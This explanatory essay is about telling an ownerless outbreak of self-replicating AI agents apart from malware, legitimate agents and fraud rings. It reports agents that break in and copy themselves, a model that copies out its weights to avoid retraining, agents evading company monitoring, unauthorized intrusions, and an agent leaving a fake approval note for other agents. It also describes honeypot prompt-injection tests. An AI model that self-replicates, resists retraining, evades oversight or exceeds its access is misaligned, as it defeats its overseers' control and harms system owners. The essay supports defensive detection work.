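# Recognizing a rogue AI outbreak from ambiguous early signals

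## What a rogue AI outbreak would be, and how close anyone has come to seeing one

A rogue AI outbreak is a population of AI agents that copies itself to new computers and that no person directs or can readily stop. An agent is an AI model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions without a person approving each one. No such outbreak has been publicly documented, but researchers have built working pieces of one in laboratories. Anyone responding to a real outbreak would first have to recognize it, which would be hard because its early signs would resemble things that network defenders see all the time.

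An analyst monitoring the network of a company that does machine-learning work might one night see a server with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run) receive a file of roughly 120 gigabytes from another machine. The server starts a program for running a language model, its processors go to full load, and within the hour it is scanning the machines around it. A colleague may have set up an experiment without telling anyone, an intruder may be stealing computing time, or a fraud ring may be running an agent on the company's hardware. Or the file may itself be an AI agent, and no person sent it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists large transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-running processes and network scanning as traces that a self-copying agent would leave. It also notes that large model transfers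 and GPU servers are routine in machine-learning work, which makes it hard for the analyst to tell these explanations apart.

The analyst's explanations differ mostly in who, if anyone, is directing the activity. The operator is the person or organisation that directs an agent or a piece of malware. The developer is the company that trained the model on which the agent runs. The developer may not know the agent exists, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without any company seeing its use. An agent is ownerless when no person or organisation currently directs it, regardless of who started it. If a criminal releases a self-copying agent and then abandons it, the agent and its copies become ownerless, even though the activity began as ordinary crime.

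### Three questions that reports run together

A rogue AI outbreak requires three conditions: an AI is making the decisions, no person directs it or has the power to stop it, and it is copying itself. Coverage of "rogue AI" tends to merge these conditions, though each can occur without the others.

The 2017 worm WannaCry copied itself without any AI, encrypting hundreds of thousands of systems within days using a repertoire of attacks that its makers had fixed in advance (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 made their own decisions, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could switch them off. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also gained access to real systems during testing (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems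 during testing*, 2026). In both of these 2026 episodes, AI acted where it had no authorization, but neither involved a population of AIs without an owner.

It also matters whether an AI is copying itself or deploying other code that does. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, were told to move a shared piece of software to a different programming language. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, every instance concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware copied itself, but the model did not, so finding AI-written code spreading across a network does not by itself show that an AI is spreading.

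Someone can also direct a program without being able to stop it. A person who writes a worm, for example, may know exactly what it is for but have no way to recall it. This matters to defenders because police can arrest an operator, and a hosting company can cut off the server from which the operator sends commands, but neither measure works against a population with no operator and no central server.

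### From a threat model to a set of tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR defined autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat from people misusing AI.

Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, split replication into four steps that they could test. First, an agent has to obtain resources, meaning money or computing power. Second, it has to get hold of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. This takes almost no effort for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the agent has to smuggle the weights out of the developer's systems. Third, it has to install the weights on new computers and start a working copy there. Fourth, it has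 to persist on those computers for long periods.

The last step makes shutdown hard. A company can stop an agent on its own servers by shutting them down. Once copies run on machines that belong to many people, responders have to find and disable every copy, and any they miss can start the process again.

Black and colleagues tested five leading models in 2025 on 86 tasks in 20 families. They judged that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. UK AISI states that the benchmark tests component tasks and not the whole sequence. Failing a necessary step therefore rules replication out, but a model that passes every step separately may still fail when it has to do them in a row.

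Developers have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. There is a reasonable case for ranking it low if other dangers would arrive sooner. But the timing is uncomfortable, because the success rate AISI measured on self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, roughly the same period.

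### Breaking in, copying, and doing it again

The component tests did not show whether a model could do the whole thing in one go. Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested this in over 1,000 runs. In the basic set-up, one machine held the agent and a full set of model files, and a second ran a web application with a single deliberate flaw. One prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a complete working model there, and no human took part after that. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

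| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% in under a year got most of the attention. The middle column shows that it came from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already broke into the target every time, but it usually failed to move a very large set of files and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4.6 usually managed both. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

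The 81% needs two qualifications. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs another model on a hijacked machine, which is most of self-replication but not all of it. The percentages also leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Counting those refusals, it left a working copy in about 15% of its runs.

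The open-weight results are less dramatic but bear more directly on an outbreak, because those models did copy themselves. In one run, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each target had a different security flaw. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

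The targets were all easy to attack, because none had the layers of defence that a real company would run, and each stored login details in a place where, as Air and colleagues concede, real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack. Each target needed GPUs and enough disk space to hold the model, and only a small fraction of servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs. The researchers think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step. Palisade's public simulator projects 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and The Decoder reports that the researchers call the projection an upper limit.

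Outside experts mostly accepted the result but doubted how far it applied. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that Palisade had shown an agent performing fairly standard intrusion steps, and that the more immediate worry was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network at every hop would be noticed.

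O'Reilly's point about noise is right for an ordinary office network, but weaker for the places that matter most here. A machine needs powerful GPUs to host a copy of a large model, and many such machines belong to organisations where people routinely move model files, so the transfer is hardest to notice in the places the agent has most reason to target. Size is also less of an obstacle if most of the infected machines never need to hold the model.

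### A worm that carries its own reasoning

Guan and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Toronto, built a worm on that principle. It runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices send their queries to that machine. The worm uses no company's service, so no company can cut it off, and it has no central point whose removal would halt the spread.

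The group released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common real-world weaknesses. On average the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. The worm also read published advisories as it ran and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended. This last result is the main difference from WannaCry. Defenders could stop WannaCry by patching a known list of flaws, but they have no such list for a worm that works out its attacks as it runs.

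The experiment provides much less evidence about how hard a worm like this would be to notice. Its makers deliberately gave it no means of concealment and built in features to contain it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a separate preprint that reviews the work, considers it stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It also notes that isolating machines, revoking credentials and patching still break the worm's paths. The Toronto paper is also a preprint and was under peer review when the group released it.

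Both experiments measured capability, because people told the AI to spread. There is less evidence on whether an agent would start copying itself when nobody asked, and the results depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite one study in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with a control rate of 0.5%. They also cite AISI's report that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. An outbreak could still happen without a spontaneous attempt if a person started one and lost control of it.

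### Small rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to assessing agents at work rather than in a purpose-built test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust.

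80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives getting more computing power as the main reason an agent might set up unapproved copies of itself. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and they often run out of computing credit before they finish. According to the same account, METR expects such deployments to fail because, to last for weeks, an agent would have to avoid every serious mistake across a long series of steps, then survive an investigation in which billing records, cloud logs and its own transcripts all had to agree. Current agents are bad at this. David Rein, METR's embedded tester at Anthropic, wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a Claude model trying to get anything meaningful done would be caught within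 days, or at most weeks.

A rogue deployment in METR's sense falls short of an outbreak because it runs on the company's own machines, need not copy itself further, and can be shut down by the company once somebody notices. As in an outbreak, though, the agents run for a while before anyone knows, which is what matters for recognition. METR's conclusion will also date quickly. It describes models from February and March 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to grow substantially within months. It tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. The companies could redact their own information or quietly leave the exercise, and METR admits it withheld some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its core assessment. Any resulting bias probably made the situation look safer than it was.

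### Whether one exists already

In May 2026 O'Reilly told reporters that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with models running locally. By the end of October 2026, no public report had confirmed a population of self-copying agents with no owner.

The warnings had become more specific by then. On October 12 Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models under 30 billion parameters could manage the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight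 model tested that completed the sequence. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

That projection is an extrapolation by a company that sells closed models and was warning about open ones. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the possibility reasonable to consider, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

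The lack of any confirmed outbreak so far is some evidence that no large one is under way. The agents METR studied made obvious mistakes, and a large population of similar agents would probably have left traces that somebody recognized. The lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence against small outbreaks, because confirming one requires establishing that a model is making the decisions, that the model itself is spreading, and that no person is directing it. A technician who finds a hijacked TV box running hot might wipe it without checking any of this.

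## Telling an outbreak apart from malware, legitimate agents and fraud rings

An observation helps a defender choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other. GPUs running at full load are about as likely when a colleague is training a model as when an AI agent has copied itself to the machine, so the ratio is close to 1 and the observation barely helps the defender tell which is happening.

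Most signs of AI activity are strong evidence against one rival explanation but almost no evidence against another. For example, code that rewrites itself is evidence against an old-fashioned worm, but a criminal's AI agent could produce it as easily as an ownerless one.

### Malware

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that conventional worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) follow the same steps on every machine they infect. An agent that works out its attack as it goes might be detectable from improvised steps, code that differs between machines, or calls to a language model.

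The best public list of improvised behaviour comes from Elastic, a security software company, which drew it from Hugging Face responders' accounts of the July 2026 breach. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart. They followed competent exploits with malformed or pointless commands, took routes that no human would choose, and left encryption keys behind. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anything. That seems right, because badly written scripts also repeat actions and tired humans also mistype commands.

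Varied code is weaker evidence of a rogue AI than it first appears. Some malware has long altered its own code with each infection to avoid detection, and a language model can now do the rewriting. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe PROMPTFLUX, a program Google documented in 2025, which prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. They also describe LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in June 2025. LAMEHUG queries a language model during an attack and runs the commands it returns, but Russian state-sponsored hackers deployed it, so it had an operator the whole time.

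Varied code also makes it harder to notice a population of agents, because the break-ins could look unrelated if every copy writes its own tools. Investigators connected Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malware from seemingly separate campaigns, because they shared code. The agent's model files would probably still match, since they stay identical from host to host unless the agent alters them. A defender who found one copy could search other machines for the same files, but if the model is open-weight, many machines also have those files because somebody downloaded them on purpose.

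Calls to a model service are similarly ambiguous. Elastic offers a rule that detects connections to well-known model services, but advises customers to use it to learn what their normal traffic looks like, since such a connection does not show malice. A lack of calls does not rule out an outbreak, since a worm can carry its own model, as the Toronto one did.

The break-in itself may look entirely familiar. Elastic compared public accounts of the Hugging Face breach with detection rules that it already sold, and found that the rules covered several stages:

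- A program that processes data suddenly starts a command shell.
- Something collects passwords and keys.
- Those keys turn up in unusual requests.
- A recently installed program contacts an unfamiliar address.

Elastic has a commercial interest in this result, and it replayed the attack using public reports and mock data. The result is still believable because the agents mostly used standard methods. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) describes the techniques as mundane and the autonomy as new.

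Rules like these can catch an intruder, but evidence of an intrusion can reveal little about who controls it, even when the controller is a large, identifiable company. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent framework had broken in. It correctly recognized the intruder as AI, but whose AI it was became clear only when OpenAI issued a statement five days later. OpenAI could switch its agents off, so this was not an ownerless outbreak.

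Defenders have usually looked for a human operator by searching for a command-and-control channel, the link through which malware receives its instructions. A channel still shows that machines are receiving instructions, but it is now weaker evidence of a human operator because another AI may be sending them. In the Hugging Face breach, according to Elastic, the channel moved itself between ordinary public services such as text-sharing sites.

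### Legitimate agents

Organisations increasingly use agents to administer their computer systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect hostile agents to blend in with these agents, since both use the same legitimate tools and interfaces. If behaviour does not distinguish the two, legitimate agents could identify themselves instead.

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for agents to identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. An agent's provider creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website then fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the signer holds the private key belonging to that address. The website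 can then recognize later requests from the same provider and allow, limit or block them.

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone has authorized the request. A provider can abandon one address and set up another. In the simplest form the draft permits, anyone who sees a signed request can reuse its signature on the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a key is stolen, the draft provides no way to revoke it immediately. The provider can remove the key from its published list, but websites will keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies.

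If an operator abandons an agent but leaves its keys online, the agent's requests will keep passing the check, and websites will see no change when the agent loses its owner. An agent that can rent a server and register a domain name could also publish its own keys.

A missing signature is very weak evidence that a request comes from a hostile agent. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about the sender from receiving an unsigned request. Suppose that 5% of legitimate agents sign their requests and no hostile agents do. A hostile agent's request is then certain to be unsigned, while a legitimate agent's request has a 95% chance of being unsigned, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 95% of legitimate agents signed, the ratio would be 20.

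A missing signature is useful evidence only where nearly all agents sign. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that governments require or encourage verifiable agent identities in critical infrastructure. If a power company admitted only signed agents to its network, an unsigned one would be worth investigating immediately.

Signing is more useful for clearing suspects. If an agent has a valid signature from a known company, the defender can ask the company about it. If the company confirms that the agent is its own and is working as intended, the investigation can end the same day.

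### Fraud rings

Suppose an investigator finds dozens of workers with false identities, operating remotely controlled computers and sending their pay into shared accounts. They could be AI agents earning money to pay for their own computing. The same pattern also fits the schemes that North Korea has used for years to place its citizens in remote technology jobs.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* (2025) describes one such scheme, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The conspirators used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Employers mailed laptops to addresses they thought were their new employees' homes. Helpers in the United States kept the machines in "laptop farms" and attached devices that let workers overseas control them. Shell companies with websites and bank accounts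 made the workers appear to belong to real American businesses.

In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reported prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two organisers. One had managed at least five helpers, who together hosted hundreds of computers. The scheme raised more than $5 million. Eight other defendants remained at large.

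Each employer saw only a remote worker whose laptop was at an American address. Its records would have looked much the same if an AI agent had been doing the work. Investigators found the hundred companies, eighty identities and shared accounts only when they combined the evidence.

Tracing the money distinguishes a fraud ring from a rogue AI more clearly than employers' logs do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* (2025) alleges that workers opened accounts under fictitious identities, moved their pay in small amounts, switched it between cryptocurrencies and mixed it with other funds. They then allegedly sent it to the North Korean government, at times through two named men, one a representative of a state bank and the other the head of a company under the defence ministry. These are allegations in a civil complaint,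 but they illustrate what investigators hope to find, a person or organisation that ultimately receives the money. An AI population with no owner would have no such recipient, so its income would go into more computing power or pile up in accounts that nobody drew on.

Payments to people can mislead investigators, though, because people can take a share of the money without being in charge. The American helpers in the 2021–2024 scheme received nearly $700,000, less than 14% of what it raised. A population of agents could hire human helpers in the same way, who might never learn what they were working for. Investigators would have to follow the bulk of the money past the helpers, which is slow. US authorities froze the $7.74 million in connection with an April 2023 indictment, but didn't ask a court for permission to keep it until June 2025. Financial evidence may be the best evidence of ownership,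 but it will often arrive too late to guide the first response.

Human rings also survive takedowns, so an investigator who sees a network return after one cannot conclude that no human is running it. In November 2025 the government announced four guilty pleas and more than $15 million in civil forfeitures, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025). Eleven months later it announced another round. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reported that this scheme had affected more than 70 companies and raised about $3 million, and that the authorities had seized 187 computers and searched more than 40 homes in Texas. The National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* adds that prosecutors had charged 14 people and that, according to the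 Justice Department, North Korea was still sending workers.

False identities no longer point to humans either. The software developer Simon Willison has described an AI agent that tried to get malicious code into a software project. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented personas and left a fake message for the next AI agent, claiming that the change had already been approved.

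### What each explanation predicts

The table compares an ownerless outbreak with malware, legitimate agents and fraud rings. Most of the predictions for these three are based on cases like those above. The predictions for an outbreak are inferred, because nobody has yet confirmed one to check them against.

| Observation | Malware with an operator | Legitimate agents | Fraud ring | Ownerless outbreak | Who could see it |
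|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps during the activity | Fixed playbook, or improvised if it uses AI | Improvised, within granted permissions | Ordinary work through employee accounts | Improvised, with odd repeats and errors | The organisation affected |
| Code on different machines | Shared, or rewritten to avoid detection | Varies with the task | Ordinary work product | May vary everywhere, while the model files stay the same | Security firms comparing samples |
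| Calls to a model service | None, unless it uses AI | Common | Possible | None if the model runs locally | Network owners, AI companies |
| Signed web requests | Rare | Some | Rare | Rare, but possible | Websites |
| Where the money goes | To the operator, often through launderers | To a known business | Into shared accounts, then to the organisers | Into computing, or nowhere | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges |
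| Who pays for computing | The operator, or victims | A customer with an account | Employers and helpers | Victims, or the agents' own earnings | Cloud companies, machine owners |
| Working hours | Constant, perhaps with pauses for human decisions | Follow schedules and requests | Follow the employers' day | Constant, with no pauses for human decisions | Anyone with detailed logs |
| Response to a takedown | Stops, or the operator rebuilds | The owner complains | Goes quiet, then returns under new names | Surviving copies continue and nobody complains | Police, hosting companies |

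The first four rows of the table mostly help establish whether an AI is acting. The last four help show whether anyone is directing it, and the victim of a break-in usually has the least access to that evidence. No single organisation could fill in the whole table.

The hours at which an agent is active deserve less weight than they tend to get. Constant activity is evidence against a human typing commands, but scripts and botnets also run all night. Pauses before major decisions would be a more useful clue. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI did 80–90% of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, while people did the rest. An agent that stops every night when it reaches a major decision is probably waiting for a person. The absence of such pauses is only weak evidence that there is no operator, because an operator can give broad instructions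 and leave the agent unattended.

A takedown can be more informative, because the defender changes something and watches what follows. If a company blocks an unexplained agent on its network and an angry colleague calls within the hour, the company has found the agent's owner. If police seize a control server and the infected machines stop their activity, something on that server was directing them. Continued activity is harder to interpret. The operator may have had a second server, or the malware may be a conventional worm like WannaCry, which needs no instructions to keep spreading. Surviving a takedown is therefore evidence about who, if anyone, controls the activity, but it doesn't indicate whether an AI is involved.

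### Counting AI attackers with a decoy

These comparisons would be easier to use if defenders knew how common each explanation was. In 2024 Palisade Research tried to count AI attackers with a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract intruders and record what they do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in various countries. Some had tempting names, such as one that appeared to belong to a government defence department.

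The servers tested visitors in two ways. The login message and the output of common commands contained hidden instructions for any AI reading them, such as to enter a secret command containing the name of the first US president. A simple script cannot follow such an instruction but a curious human can, so the researchers also timed the replies. In their own trials, AI agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, while humans needed several seconds to read and type. Timing alone would not have worked, since most scripted attacks were as fast as the AI agents.

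In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which 8, or about one in a million, came from potential AI agents. Even those eight are doubtful. One visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a human playing along. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the same project, counted only one visitor that had passed both tests when its total was 7,584,034 interactions.

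By December 2025 the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. Ten of the 14 detections came from three internet addresses, so there may be fewer separate attackers than detections. The rate of detections had fallen slightly since the original paper, while AI systems had become much better at hacking.

The decoys accepted only one kind of connection and covered a small part of the internet, so their results do not establish that AI attacks were becoming rarer. The test has also become dated. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly train models to resist the hidden instructions it relies on. They also cite an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with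 19% without them. Their own decoys avoid hidden instructions and instead ask the visitor to write something, such as a record of a proposed change, before handing over the passwords it is trying to get. The team tested these decoys on agents that it ran itself, so the results do not show how many AI attackers are at large.

Palisade's counts are best read as a minimum number of attempts, not attackers, on one type of server. They don't include a figure for ownerless agents, because neither test checked for ownership. Only one follow-up step came close to checking, by asking the agent to reveal its original instructions, which might have shown what somebody had sent it to do. That request failed in the clearest detection in the 2024 paper.

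### Why most alarms would be false

A base rate is how common an explanation is before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. Nobody knows the base rate of ownerless agents, but any plausible figure is low, and when a base rate is low, even a good test can produce more false alarms than real detections.

A cluster is a group of machines or accounts that appear to act together. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 suspicious clusters is an ownerless population of agents, and that a test flags 90% of the ownerless clusters and 1% of the others. Out of 10 million suspicious clusters, 100 are ownerless, and the test flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 99,999 of the other 9,999,900. Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged clusters, or about 0.09%, are ownerless.

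The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 90 times as likely for an ownerless cluster as for any other, since 90% divided by 1% is 90. The odds before the test were 1 to 99,999, and multiplying by 90 makes them 90 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,111. An outbreak is therefore still very unlikely after a flag.

If each flag took half an hour to check, a team would need about 50,000 hours to find its 90 real cases, or roughly a year's work for 25 people. Changing one assumption at a time shows where improvement would help:

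| Change to the example | Probability that a flagged cluster is ownerless |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.09% |
| The test catches every ownerless cluster | 0.10% |
| Wrong flags fall from 1% to 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.001% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 clusters is ownerless | 8% |

Fewer false alarms or a higher base rate would make a flag much stronger evidence of an outbreak, but a more sensitive test would barely help here. If responders confirmed one outbreak, the same flag on a similar machine the next day would deserve far more attention, because ownerless clusters would be less rare among the suspects. Analysts can get some of this benefit before an outbreak is confirmed by testing only machines that could host a model and have recently received one.

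A second test helps only if its errors differ from the first test's. Two tests with a ratio of 90 each would have a combined ratio of 8,100 if their errors were independent, which would raise the probability in the original example to about 7.5%. But if a company's own agents set off the first test because they type quickly and improvise, they will probably also set off a second test that looks for AI-written code.

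### Detecting an AI does not detect the absence of an operator

By the same arithmetic, better AI detectors cannot settle the question on their own. Suppose AI agents run 10,000 of the 10 million clusters, and 100 of those are the ownerless ones. A perfect AI detector would flag all 10,000, of which 1% would be ownerless. Adding a second perfect detector would leave that figure at 1%. An operated agent and an ownerless agent can use the same model, tools and tricks, so a test that only detects AI has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

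Further progress has to come from evidence about control. Suppose investigators trace the money from one of these 10,000 clusters and find that none of it reaches a person. If this would be true of every ownerless cluster but only 1 in 20 operated ones, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the probability rises from 1% to about 17%. These figures are invented, but one such finding would raise the probability more than any number of additional AI detectors.

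Detection researchers already separate the question of who is behind an attack from the question of what is carrying it out, though their categories can blur the two. Pasquini and colleagues make this distinction, and their method, a form of model fingerprinting, addresses only what is carrying out the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask which activity is agentic and, separately, who is responsible for an agent and under whose authority it acts. However, they frame the first question as a choice between agentic and human-directed activity, and an agent's activity can be both. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, sorts attackers into scripted bots, autonomous AI agents and skilled humans. These categories are useful for deciding what kind of decoy to build, but they group a criminal's agent with an ownerless one.

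It is already common to recognize an AI without knowing who runs it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. They had not yet traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company. Those agents may well all have had operators who had not come forward.

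The only evidence that an AI agent has no operator is the absence of signs of one, such as payments to a person, incoming instructions, or complaints when a server goes down. A careful criminal would also try to avoid leaving these signs, so their absence is stronger evidence when the observer would have been likely to notice an operator. A cloud company that can check who opened an account, who pays for it and who logs in has some reason to think an agent has no operator if none of those records leads to a person, while a company that sees only the attack on its own network has almost none. Even if a defender obtained the agent's original instructions, they would show what somebody once told it to do, but not whether that person was still in charge.

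## How long novel malware went unrecognized, from the Morris worm to SolarWinds

Somebody has to notice an attack before anyone can ask who controls it. The discovery lag is the time from the start of an activity to its recognition for what it is. In three well-documented cases of novel malware, this lag ranged from under seven hours to more than a year. People wrote all three programs and no AI was involved, so the cases can only suggest how long an outbreak of AI agents might go unrecognized.

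| | Morris worm | Stuxnet (2009–2010 versions) | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activity | 2 November 1988, about 5pm | 23 June 2009 | Break-in by September 2019, altered updates from March 2020 |
| First known anomaly noticed | About 10pm the same evening | By June 2010 | Late May 2020 |
| Correct diagnosis | 11:40pm the same evening | June 2010 as malware, August 2010 as sabotage | December 2020 |
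| Public warning | About 2:30am the next morning | 17 June 2010 | 13 December 2020 |
| From first activity to diagnosis | Under 7 hours | Almost a year | At least 15 months from the break-in, over 8 from the updates |

### The Morris worm jammed its own warning

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program that broke into Unix computers and copied itself. Each copy hid itself fairly well. It deleted its files from the disk, blanked out the command that had started it, and kept replacing itself with a fresh process so that no single process appeared to run for long (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*).

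People noticed the worm because so many copies ran at once. When two copies were running on one machine, one was supposed to shut down, but only after it had spent some time guessing passwords. One copy in seven skipped the check and never shut down, so copies piled up until the machines could do little else. At the University of Utah, the load average, which counts the programs waiting for a processor, was heading for 100 on a machine that would normally have stayed below 10. Two people at Berkeley noticed an unusual load soon after the worm got in, and by 11:40pm researchers there knew two of the ways it spread.

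Other people who saw the same symptoms found ordinary explanations or ignored them. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) recounts that Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab took the worm for "a local runaway program". His group killed the stray processes and went out for dinner before working out that a virus was arriving by mail. At about 4am another MIT programmer saw one odd error message and ignored it because he had coursework to finish. Spafford himself blamed a recurring hardware fault at Purdue University and asked for a restart. His machines were too overloaded for him to read his mail, which included a warning about the worm.

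The best-known warning came from Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard whom Morris had telephoned. At 3:34am on Thursday, Sudduth anonymously posted three steps for stopping the worm to a mailing list that many network administrators read. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message sat at one relay for 20 hours and took 6 more to reach MIT, but the routing record they print beside this account implies that it arrived at 5:59am on Saturday, about 50 hours after he sent it. Spafford puts the delay at "well over 24 hours" and blames the load on machines and networks. By any of these figures, the steps arrived after most of the work against the worm was over.

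Defenders caused some of the disruption. Many sites disconnected from the internet for safety, which cut them off from the fixes Berkeley was sending out. At about 8am, a Berkeley researcher identified a third method the worm used to attack and emailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for more than 12 hours. Chesnais had anticipated the problem in a 3:10am notice, which said the Media Lab would refuse outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

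The telephone worked better, though the MIT group had some trouble convincing a stranger who answered at Berkeley that they were not the attackers. Responders to an outbreak of agents would have a worse version of this problem, because an agent can write a plausible warning or denial. They would need to agree in advance on whom to call and how to check who is speaking.

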